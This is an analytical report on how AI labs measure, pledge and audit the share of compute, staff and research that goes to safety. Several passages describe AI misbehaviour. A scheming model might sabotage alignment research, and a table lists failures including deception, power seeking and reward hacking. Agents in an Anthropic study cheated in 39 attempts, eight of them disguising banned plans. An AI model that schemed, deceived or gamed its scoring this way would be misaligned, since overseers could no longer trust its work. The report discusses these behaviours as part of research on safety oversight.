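*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at AISI, describes how such a plan could continue over several generations of models. People and AI agents together estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the lab deploys that model, which then helps to assess its successor. The plan requires a trustworthy first model. It also works better if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last,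 so that the older one can still do the research needed to align it.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a limited version of this in an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents ten problems to fix in small open models.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes otherwise |
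| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when the user disguises it |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says things it knows are false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Changes what it writes according to a person's demographic group |
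| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

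The score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five tests, which multiplies the results together and takes the corresponding root. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third therefore scored zero, though its ordinary average was 40%. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

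On all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the original model on a test they had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the agents didn't eliminate the failures. In two runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

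Chen and colleagues "do not treat this as a direct comparison", because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, which suggests that the agents were being compared with untested first drafts. A fairer test would have let the human researchers see their scores and try again.

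The study offers better evidence about price. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's idea, though the $128 excludes the chips used for training. As with cheaper turbines, cheaper agents could lower safety's share of a lab's spending without reducing its safety work.

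In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This is close to the 2023 plan, in which a weaker model helps align a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the 65% probably overstates how well the training would work elsewhere.

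### How much AI research is already automated

Anthropic published an index of automation in September 2026, alongside its compute figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company examined internal records, including Slack messages, and rated its research and development on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without a person. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

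Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. These figures combine safety and capability research, and they measure who does the work, not how much it contributes to progress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI-generated work carries risks.

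OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has already reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. The agents in Anthropic's study were closer to the intern, because people chose the failures and the tests.

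It is much less clear that agents can do open-ended research. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) describes a preprint in which researchers at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions found that agents could not yet do it. Alignment research includes many open-ended problems, so the results on the ten failures may not carry over to the rest of the field.

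### Building the model and using it

A lab can count the hours a research model spends on safety, but no part of the cost of training the model belongs to safety alone, because the same training run also supports the model's other work.

Suppose the lab with the $1,000m research budget spends $300m of its capability money on training a research model and $100m on running it. If 20% of the model's hours go to pure safety projects, $20m of the running cost goes to safety. Adding the $30m of existing pure safety work brings the safety total to $50m. If the lab still counts its older mixed project as capability, its safety share depends on how it classifies the $300m training cost.

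| Treatment of the $300m | Added to the $50m | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| All capability | Nothing | 5% |
| Divided by hours of use | $60m | 11% |
| Shapley value | $150m | 20% |
| Stand-alone cost | $300m | 35% |

The range is so wide because the lab would have built the model anyway, while the safety team would have needed the whole model even if it were the only user. Safety's incremental cost is therefore zero and its stand-alone cost is the full $300m. The Shapley value is halfway between them, at $150m.

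If the lab splits the training cost by hours of use, safety's share depends on how much other teams use the system. If the capability teams doubled their use and the safety team's stayed the same, safety's share of the $300m would fall from $60m to about $33m. The lab would do better to report the whole training cost as capability spending and publish the hours of use separately.

Labs can already record their use of AI agents in some detail. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI did 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. The median researcher's use would cost more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. The company also sorted the agents' output by stage of research, such as designing experiments or analysing results. It could presumably sort the same records into safety and other work, though an agent that repairs shared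 training software would serve both.

If outside prices include a margin that helps pay for training, a lab that charges its safety team those prices has already assigned the team some of the building cost. Adding a share of the $300m would count some of that cost twice.

Hours of use can also change quickly. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. A lab could move its agents from safety to capability research just as fast, so one week's figure is weak evidence about the rest of the year.

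### Capability progress as a way to make AI safer

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". If so, money spent on capability now could make safety research much cheaper later. At the prices in Anthropic's study, $1.5m buys 10,000 hours of a researcher's time or 375,000 hours of an agent's. An agent's hour may be worth far less than a researcher's, but even at a tenth of the value, the same money would buy nearly four times as much work from agents. A lab that took this view might reasonably spend little on safety research until its agents were good enough to do it.

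But a lab could defend almost any capability spending this way. The defense would be more convincing if the lab reserved a stated number of agent hours for safety and reported whether it used them. Anthropic has published a similar figure for compute, reporting that about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research goes to safety.

Even many hours of research by agents would help little if the work was wrong. A scheming model could sabotage the research meant to align its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that using agents for alignment research could fail even without sabotage, because much of it requires judgements that people often get wrong. Training agents to win human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The agents may also share blind spots. If five independent checks each had a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, all five would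 miss it about 0.03% of the time. If the checks shared one blind spot, all five could miss it 20% of the time.

In Anthropic's study, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan. The researchers excluded the cheating they found, and none of it produced a method they reported. But they used Claude Opus 4.8 both for the agents and to confirm suspected cheating, so the reviewer may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

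### When the same model speeds up its successor

The other objection is that the lab will also use the model to build a more capable one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that estimate very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

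Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drove the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

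Whether automation helps safety overall depends largely on whether it speeds up safety research or capability research more. Suppose a lab could build a dangerous system in four years and needs three years of safety research to make it safe. If AI doubles the speed of capability research, the system arrives in two years, so safety research must go at least 1.5 times as fast to finish by then. At 1.2 times, it would take two and a half years and finish six months late.

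Nobody seems to have published a safety figure comparable to METR's 1.9. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. They want companies to track the pace of automation in each kind of research. Chen and colleagues have a similar concern about their own method. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes to train, but some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days. Capability research usually gets feedback sooner, so it could advance faster even if the agents were equally good at both.

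A lab could respond by restricting what it uses a new model for. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own over time. The reported rule covers only capability work, so the safety team could presumably use the model from the first day. Anthropic would then have to decide whether an agent could work during the wait on reducing hallucinations, an improvement customers also want.

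## Pledges and outside estimates of AI safety's share

Amodei's waiting period commits Anthropic to a length of time, whereas OpenAI pledged a share of its compute when it announced its Superalignment team in 2023. Researchers have since asked other labs to commit a share of their money or chips to safety. Labs publish little about how they divide their resources, so outsiders have tried to estimate safety's share from job titles and publications.

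### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. The 20% applies only to compute OpenAI had secured by then, so the pledge becomes a smaller share of the company's total compute as it acquires more.

Many readers missed this. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. In a 2024 letter to the company, US senators asked whether it would honour its commitment of "20 percent of its computing resources".

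The team didn't know how much computing power it was due. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune (Kahn, 2024), quotes a source who said nobody ever explained how to calculate the amount. The pledge could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for the first three years and the bulk in the fourth.

If OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023 and the number doubled every year, it would have 150,000 chip-years over four years. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

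| Reading of the pledge | Chips for alignment | Total | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the 2023 chips each year | 500 | 2,000 chip-years | 1.3% |
| 20% of the 2023 chips each year | 2,000 | 8,000 chip-years | 5.3% |
| 20% of all chips, including new ones | 2,000, rising to 16,000 | 30,000 chip-years | 20% |

The wording rules out the last reading but allows the other two, depending on whether "compute" means a number of chips or a fixed amount of processing. "Secured" is also vague, since a company can order chips years before they arrive.

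Kahn's half-dozen sources said the team of about 25 people never got close to 20%, however the pledge was interpreted. Its regular budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, was far smaller, and executives routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. Five said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and then stopped coming to work. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

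Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a public reply and described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. In its 2024 reply to the senators, OpenAI said it had always meant the pledged compute for safety work throughout the company, not only for Superalignment, and that it was still keeping its promise.

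The original announcement partly supports OpenAI, because the company wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and in its reply to the senators it said the compute was for "AI safety". That wider category could include misuse filters and safety training for the current version of ChatGPT, work that OpenAI had described in the announcement as separate from the new team's.

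Kahn's sources were anonymous, but they agreed with one another and with Leike's public statement, so the team probably was short of computing power. Their account is weaker evidence about what OpenAI as a whole spent on aligning superintelligence. Nobody can yet show that OpenAI missed its deadline, because the four years run until July 2027. A company that planned to do most of the work in the final year would have looked much the same in 2024 as one that had abandoned the plan. OpenAI could have avoided most of this uncertainty by promising a number of chip-hours for each year.

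### A third of research budgets

In October 2023 a group of prominent AI researchers called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use, Insurance Journal reported. The group included a Nobel laureate and three winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024) describes spending a third of a budget on safety as comparable to what companies and public funders spend on AI capabilities. That is a little generous, since a company that spent the rest on capabilities would still spend twice as much on them as on safety. The two would be equal only if another third went to something else.

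The researchers count nine areas of work. Five are meant to make AI reliably safe:

- overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing output
- keeping behaviour predictable in new situations
- interpretability
- reducing bias and representing the values of more people
- preparing for failures that researchers have so far seen only in theory or in the lab

The other four are meant to help governments manage AI or to limit the damage if something goes wrong. They are tests for dangerous abilities, tests of whether a model tends to use them, assessments of the risks to society, and defences against threats such as AI-enabled cyberattacks.

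This list is much broader than the one in OpenAI's pledge. A tool that protects a hospital from AI-enabled hacking would count, even though it doesn't make any model safer. Bengio and colleagues separate these areas from capability research because, they argue, bigger models alone won't solve them. This resembles the test that Ren and colleagues proposed. But Bengio and colleagues accept that some kinds of robustness improve with model size, and they give no rule for a project that serves both safety and capabilities.

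The lab with the $1,000m research budget would need to spend about $333m on safety. Its safety spending is $130m if its mixed project counts in full and $30m if the project doesn't count, so it is about $203m or $303m short.

Bengio and colleagues argue for the one-third figure without calculating it. They say the problems need dedicated work and have had comparatively little, and they cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. Those estimates cover the whole field and count papers instead of money, so they are weak evidence about any company's budget. Still, one-third is a large enough demand that a shortfall can be seen without precise accounting. The example lab's share is between 3% and 13% under every rule, well below a third.

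### A quarter of compute at a set capability level

On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026) argues in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that labs should promise to give safety 25% of compute by the time models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more as capability rises further. The ECI combines many benchmark results into one score. ptd puts GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of the attack described below, at 169.

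The 25% figure is based on nuclear power. ptd cites sources that put safety at 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost, as a lower bound, and takes the midpoint.

The trigger also rests on a comparison with the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700bn and the damage from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the worst AI attack so far, at $3–6bn. METR's time horizon used to double with every five ECI points, so ptd assumes that danger does too. Getting from the Binance figure to the Chernobyl figure takes about seven or eight doublings, or 34 to 39 points. That gives a level of 203 to 208, which presumably explains the choice of 205.

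ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate. The answer depends on it almost entirely, since the same calculation gives a level of about 238 to 248 if danger doubles every ten points instead of every five. The size of one hack also depends on how much money the victim held, as well as on what the model could do.

The nuclear share is an awkward model for a pledge. Regulators generally require a reactor to meet safety standards, and the 20–30% is roughly the cost of meeting them. A lab could devote 25% of its compute to safety without meeting any standard. Nuclear engineers also know fairly well what a containment building or a backup cooling system will do, whereas AI researchers often don't know whether a safety method will work.

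ptd doesn't claim that 25% would be enough. The AI Futures Project's model associates 210 points with AI that outperforms top human experts, and ptd says that asking for 25% on the eve of such a system "seems like a bad joke" next to stricter plans. The argument is that labs might actually agree to it, and that a modest commitment with a clear trigger would set a precedent for a larger one. That seems reasonable, provided the labs also agree on what counts. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative breakdown, for example, a quarter of all compute is about 37% of research compute.

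A pledged share also leaves open who gives up the compute. Gan compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models.

In one version of the model, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Taking compute for safety research from customers, especially early on, cuts that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how well safety research works, but they illustrate that a lab could keep a 25% pledge without slowing capability research. That might disappoint people who support the pledge because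 they want a slowdown.

### Counting safety staff

In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the labs how many people they employed on safety. They declined to say, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. The column, carried by Mint, reports that Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four labs together had an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees, so safety's share of staff was at most 3.4%.

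Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. It included work on aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and preventing harm to users' mental health. It also considered people with generic job titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws).

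OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but none offered an alternative figure. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function". It said Glass.ai's figure of 119 safety staff materially understated the number of its people whose day job was reducing risks from advanced AI. Google DeepMind also said that people across the company contributed to safety.

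Anthropic's objection is valid but limited. If 1,000 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they do as much safety work as 100 full-time staff, but a count of full-time safety staff misses all of them. A count based on public profiles also misses people who have no profile or describe their jobs vaguely. It could also be too high, since it may include people who take part in a bug bounty but aren't employees.

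But the objection is also convenient for labs, because outsiders can't check it. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions better could call a tenth, half or all of that work safety. Labs that consider the estimate too low could use their payroll records to publish a better one, along with their definition of safety work.

The denominator also makes the share look smaller, because the 11,000 employees include people in sales, law and recruitment, who work on neither safety nor capability. If half of all employees did technical work, the same 373 people would be nearly 7% of technical staff.

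Even an exact count would reveal little about influence. The column complains that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, the 84 pages of moral guidelines for its Claude models. Anthropic may well have too few people on an important job, but the example also shows that one employee, less than 1% of Glass.ai's total for the company, can affect how every Claude model behaves.

### Counting publications

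*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts publications instead of people. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023.

One of Google's Gemini models read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capability or something else. The author counted a title as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how safety's share had changed over time. Rounding loses some information. If five titles each have a 40% chance of being about safety, about two of them probably are, but the method counts none.

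Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI and seemed to rise slightly at Google DeepMind. It clearly fell at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. The author concluded that this reputation came mostly from around 2023, but also suggested a less worrying explanation for the fall, that the teams behind products such as Claude Code had started to publish more.

Readers pointed out that the study left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place the company publishes many of its safety posts. One commenter listed more than a dozen missing items, including posts on lie detection and a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI, and the author agreed that a second version should include them. Readers also noted that Google DeepMind publishes many scientific papers unrelated to language models. These lower safety's share of its papers but aren't evidence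 of how it develops Gemini.

The author had expected labs to publish successful results after about six months. The most serious criticism came from a commenter, who replied that frontier labs seldom publish the research that improves their best models, although many still publish safety research, even when it is commercially useful. If that is right, only private data could answer the question.

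Suppose a lab completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects in a year. It publishes eight of the safety projects and 12 of the capability projects, so safety makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its projects. If it publishes 28 capability projects the next year and everything else stays the same, safety's share of publications drops to 22%. An outsider would see a steep decline in safety research even though the lab's mix of projects hadn't changed. Anthropic's downward trend could partly reflect a similar change in what it publishes.

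The count also gives every publication equal weight, as the author acknowledges, so a short blog post counts as much as a paper that took a large team a year. Weighting papers by the number of authors would help a little but would still leave out unpublished work.

### Why the figures cannot be compared

The last column of this table gives the likely error if someone reads each figure as safety's share of a lab's current research.

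| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% pledge | Compute for aligning superintelligence | Compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | Much too high, because OpenAI has grown and may not have delivered |
| One-third demand | Money for nine areas of safety and ethical use | AI research budget | Much too high, because it is a target |
| 25% proposal | Compute for safety | Compute when models reach 205 ECI points | Probably much too high, because it is a target for later models |
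| 3.4% of staff | 373 people in full-time safety roles | More than 11,000 employees in all jobs | Probably too low |
| 1–3% of publications | AI papers about safety | AI papers from the whole field | Unclear, because the papers aren't only from labs |
| Labs' own publications | Titles that Gemini rated as safety | Selected blog posts and papers | Probably too high overall, though the count misses many Anthropic posts |

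The 3.4% is a share of people at four companies, while the 20% is a share of OpenAI's chips at a date in 2023, so comparing them does not show that labs delivered about a sixth of what OpenAI promised. A lab could keep the pledge in full with 3.4% of its staff working on safety, or employ far more safety researchers and give them hardly any chips.

Although the 20% and the 25% both refer to compute, the 25% comes to ten to forty times as many chips in the example with 10,000 chips. In the fourth year, when the company has 80,000 chips, the pledge gives alignment 500 or 2,000 of them, while a quarter would be 20,000.

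Figures for the same lab can differ just as much. Suppose the lab with the $1,000m research budget has 2,000 employees, including 800 researchers, 80 of whom work only on safety. Pure safety work gets 3% of the research money, 4% of all staff and 10% of the researchers. Its share of the money is lowest mainly because capability research uses most of the chips. If the lab publishes 20 safety papers and 20 others, safety also makes up half of its published research. A supporter could then quote 50% and a critic 3%, both correctly calculated.

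Repeating one method every year would be more informative than comparing different methods, because many of that method's errors would stay about the same. For example, Glass.ai could count safety staff at the same four labs again in 2027. But a lab could still raise its figure by changing job titles, and an outsider using LinkedIn would struggle to tell that from hiring.

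## Measuring and auditing the share of compute spent on safety

A lab can measure its chip use more precisely than an outsider can count its safety staff, because the lab can record who starts each job and how long it runs. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it divides its research compute, and it plans to publish such measures regularly.

### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Safety work accounted for 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. This share covers work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

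News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni, Business Today and Mint describe it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, which AI carries out largely by itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

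The 12% is most likely safety's share of AI-driven research. Several outlets reported it that way within about a day of Anthropic's post, while EconoTimes published its account more than a month later. Ghaffary's range also makes sense only if both figures are safety's share. The term "safety monitoring" is too narrow, though, because the work includes interpretability.

On that reading, AI-driven research could have used at most half of Anthropic's research compute, because otherwise safety's share of the total would have exceeded 6%. If AI-driven research used a quarter, safety received only 4% of the compute used for the remaining research. People may still have directed the largest training runs, which would count as capability work.

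Anthropic warned that safety research may need less compute than training, and Business Today adds that some safety research relies more on human expertise. A single week can also be unrepresentative. If safety projects use 6,000 chips every week and other research uses 94,000, safety's share is 6%. When the lab starts a training run on another 50,000 chips, that share falls to 4%, even though safety projects still use 6,000 chips. Anthropic expects the figures to change if companies agree to slow down.

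The 6% also excludes the compute used to serve customers. Gan cites accounts in which at least 73% of Anthropic's 2026 compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research took exactly 73%, safety's 6% of research compute would be about 4.4% of the total.

Labs also use several kinds of chip, so they have to convert their chip counts to a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares chips by their rated speed at 8-bit calculations, and counts one of Nvidia's GB200 chips as about 2.5 of its older H100s. If a lab gave its safety teams 10,000 H100s and everyone else 40,000 GB200s, safety would have 20% of the chips but only about 9% of the compute.

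### The company's own label

Soni reported that Anthropic counts work evenly balanced between safety and capability as capability, but the company's total could still overstate safety compute. If a project is 60% about safety and the company counts all of it as safety, it overstates that project's contribution.

In the example of the lab with a $1,000m research budget, $30m goes to pure safety work and $100m to a mixed project. The managers think usefulness alone would have cost more than safety alone, so they would probably label the mixed project as capability work and report a safety share of 3%. If they decided it was mainly about safety, they would report 13%. If they instead divided it into ten parts of $10m and judged four to be mainly about safety, they would report 7%.

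An outsider who saw only the published percentage couldn't tell which of these the managers had done. The company's label is still useful because the company knows its projects best, but readers would need examples of how it labelled difficult cases.

### Counting any capability benefit as capability

Larsen and Dean's rule, from November 2026, does not require a judgement about balance. The mixed project counts as capability because it makes models more useful, so the example lab's safety share is 3%, however important the project is for safety.

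The lab would still have to judge whether its pure safety work counts as non-capability research. Larsen and Dean count compute as capability if it has "any positive capabilities effects", but they define non-capability research as having "minimal" effects. The 3% would probably stay the same under the "minimal" test, but it could fall towards zero under the "any" test, because an interpretability project from which the lab learned something small about training would count as capability.

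Non-capability research isn't necessarily safety research either. Westover and Sheffield would exclude some "narrow product development" from the capability total. If $50m of the example lab's spending went to such work, its non-capability share would be 8%, but its safety share would still be 3%. Westover and Sheffield also think it doesn't matter how a lab classifies work that uses very little compute. That is sensible for a limit on AI progress but less so for measuring safety research, some of which needs little compute.

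Larsen and Dean illustrate the disclosure they want with an invented lab, before and after it moves compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Research with little or no capability effect | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
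| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The non-capability share of research rises from 6% to 37%, although the compute for that research less than triples, from 4% to 11% of the lab's total. Most of the rise comes from the cut to capability research. If non-capability research had stayed at 4% of total compute, its share of research would still have reached 17%. So a rising share of research can mean that a lab is slowing its capability research, doing more safety research, or both. The share of total compute is a more direct measure of the change in safety work, provided that the lab's total compute and its mix of non-capability research stay the same.

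Larsen and Dean care mostly about the slowdown. They roughly estimate that capping capability compute at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They doubt this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on stronger measures.

### How an audit would work

Under this proposal, a lab would log every job that runs on its chips. For research jobs, the log would include the owner, the type of chip, the chip-hours, and the code and data. For a model in use, it would include how much text the model processed and, for outside customers, whether the results fed into training. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability work and other work.

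The lab would then publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, with estimated errors and the ratios it used to convert between chips. It would also describe perhaps 30 of its non-capability projects, chosen at random with odds proportional to the compute each used, so that the projects that add most to the total would be the most likely to appear. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure.

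If a fraction m of the non-capability compute really belongs under capability, and each of the 30 draws is independent, the chance that the sample includes at least one mislabelled project is

1 − (1 − m)³⁰

| Share of non-capability compute that is mislabelled | Chance that the sample includes some of it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 96% |

A small sample is therefore quite likely to catch widespread mislabelling, as long as readers can recognise it from the project descriptions. If they recognise only half of the mislabelled projects, the chance of catching the 5% case drops from 79% to 53%. Mixed projects may well be this hard to judge, since the same experiment can honestly be described as either safety research or product development.

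Misclassification is the main weakness of any such audit. An auditor can check chip-hours against records, but needs expertise and judgement to decide what the work was for or what it will lead to. Larsen and Dean say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to misreport, but think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%.

If that error means 6% of a lab's total compute, it is small compared with the 64% that goes to capability research but larger than the 4% that goes to other research. The same audit could confirm that a lab had cut capability research by more than half, yet barely distinguish a safety share of 2% from one of 8%. An audit of the safety share would have to examine the smaller category much more closely.

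Larsen and Dean want labs to publish the figures where misreporting carries a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, then moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect this to make executives and board members check the figures more carefully to avoid making a false statement.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs verified disclosures of how labs use their compute. For example, a ban on using new models for research would be hard to enforce if auditors didn't know what a lab was using all its compute for. Lifland has only medium confidence in the overall argument, but this part seems right, and it makes the disclosures worth having even without an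 agreed definition of safety research.

Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor key figures, including these. It says they will have access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams. METR's separate review of how fast Anthropic's models were improving is some evidence that a lab will allow this. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish says METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. But the public saw a heavily redacted report. If compute audits worked the same way, most people would have to trust the auditor's judgement about which projects were safety research.

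### Counting safety research only if the lab publishes it

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a rule meant to avoid classification. A lab would have to either spend a minimum share of its compute on "transparent" safety research, whose results it publishes, or donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. It would also publish the code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask an auditor for permission to withhold more, but the auditor would make sure they published any progress on capability.

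A lab that used this compute for capability research would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors by publishing the results, which gives it less reason to do so. The auditor could mostly check whether the lab had published the work, which is easier than deciding what the work was for.

This probably weakens the incentive without removing it. Suppose an experiment would save a lab $30m if it kept the result secret, but only $5m if competitors could copy it. Because the rule requires the lab to spend the compute on published research anyway, the experiment is still worth $5m more to the lab than a safety project with no commercial use. The incentive also depends on the market, because the $5m might disappear if competitors used the result to cut their prices.

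Making labs publish their capability findings would also work against a policy meant to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project hopes that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with worse algorithms to steal, but a publication rule would give those companies some algorithms without any theft. Anthropic's published safety research on induction heads is a mild example, since it gave other teams ideas for new model designs.

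The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that a lab required to publish all its code might keep its latest methods out of its safety experiments, which could make the research less informative about the models people use. It would therefore begin with a floor of about 5% of all compute, which it considers low enough to be acceptable even if all of it effectively went to capability. It would adjust the rules until they seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, then raise the floor to perhaps 25%.

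If research takes 73% of Anthropic's compute, the safety work it reports uses 4.4% of the total, which is close to the starting floor. To meet the floor, Anthropic would have to publish nearly all of that work and add a little more. A private project could count as safety under Anthropic's own label but fail this rule, while a published project with a large capability benefit could pass the rule without counting under the label.

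The full version of the proposal would also require labs to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. With 25% for transparent safety research, at most 5% would remain for capability research, so safety would get at least 83% of research compute. Since the public could read the safety work, it would be easier to judge than a percentage alone. But someone would still have to check whether much of it was only loosely related to safety.

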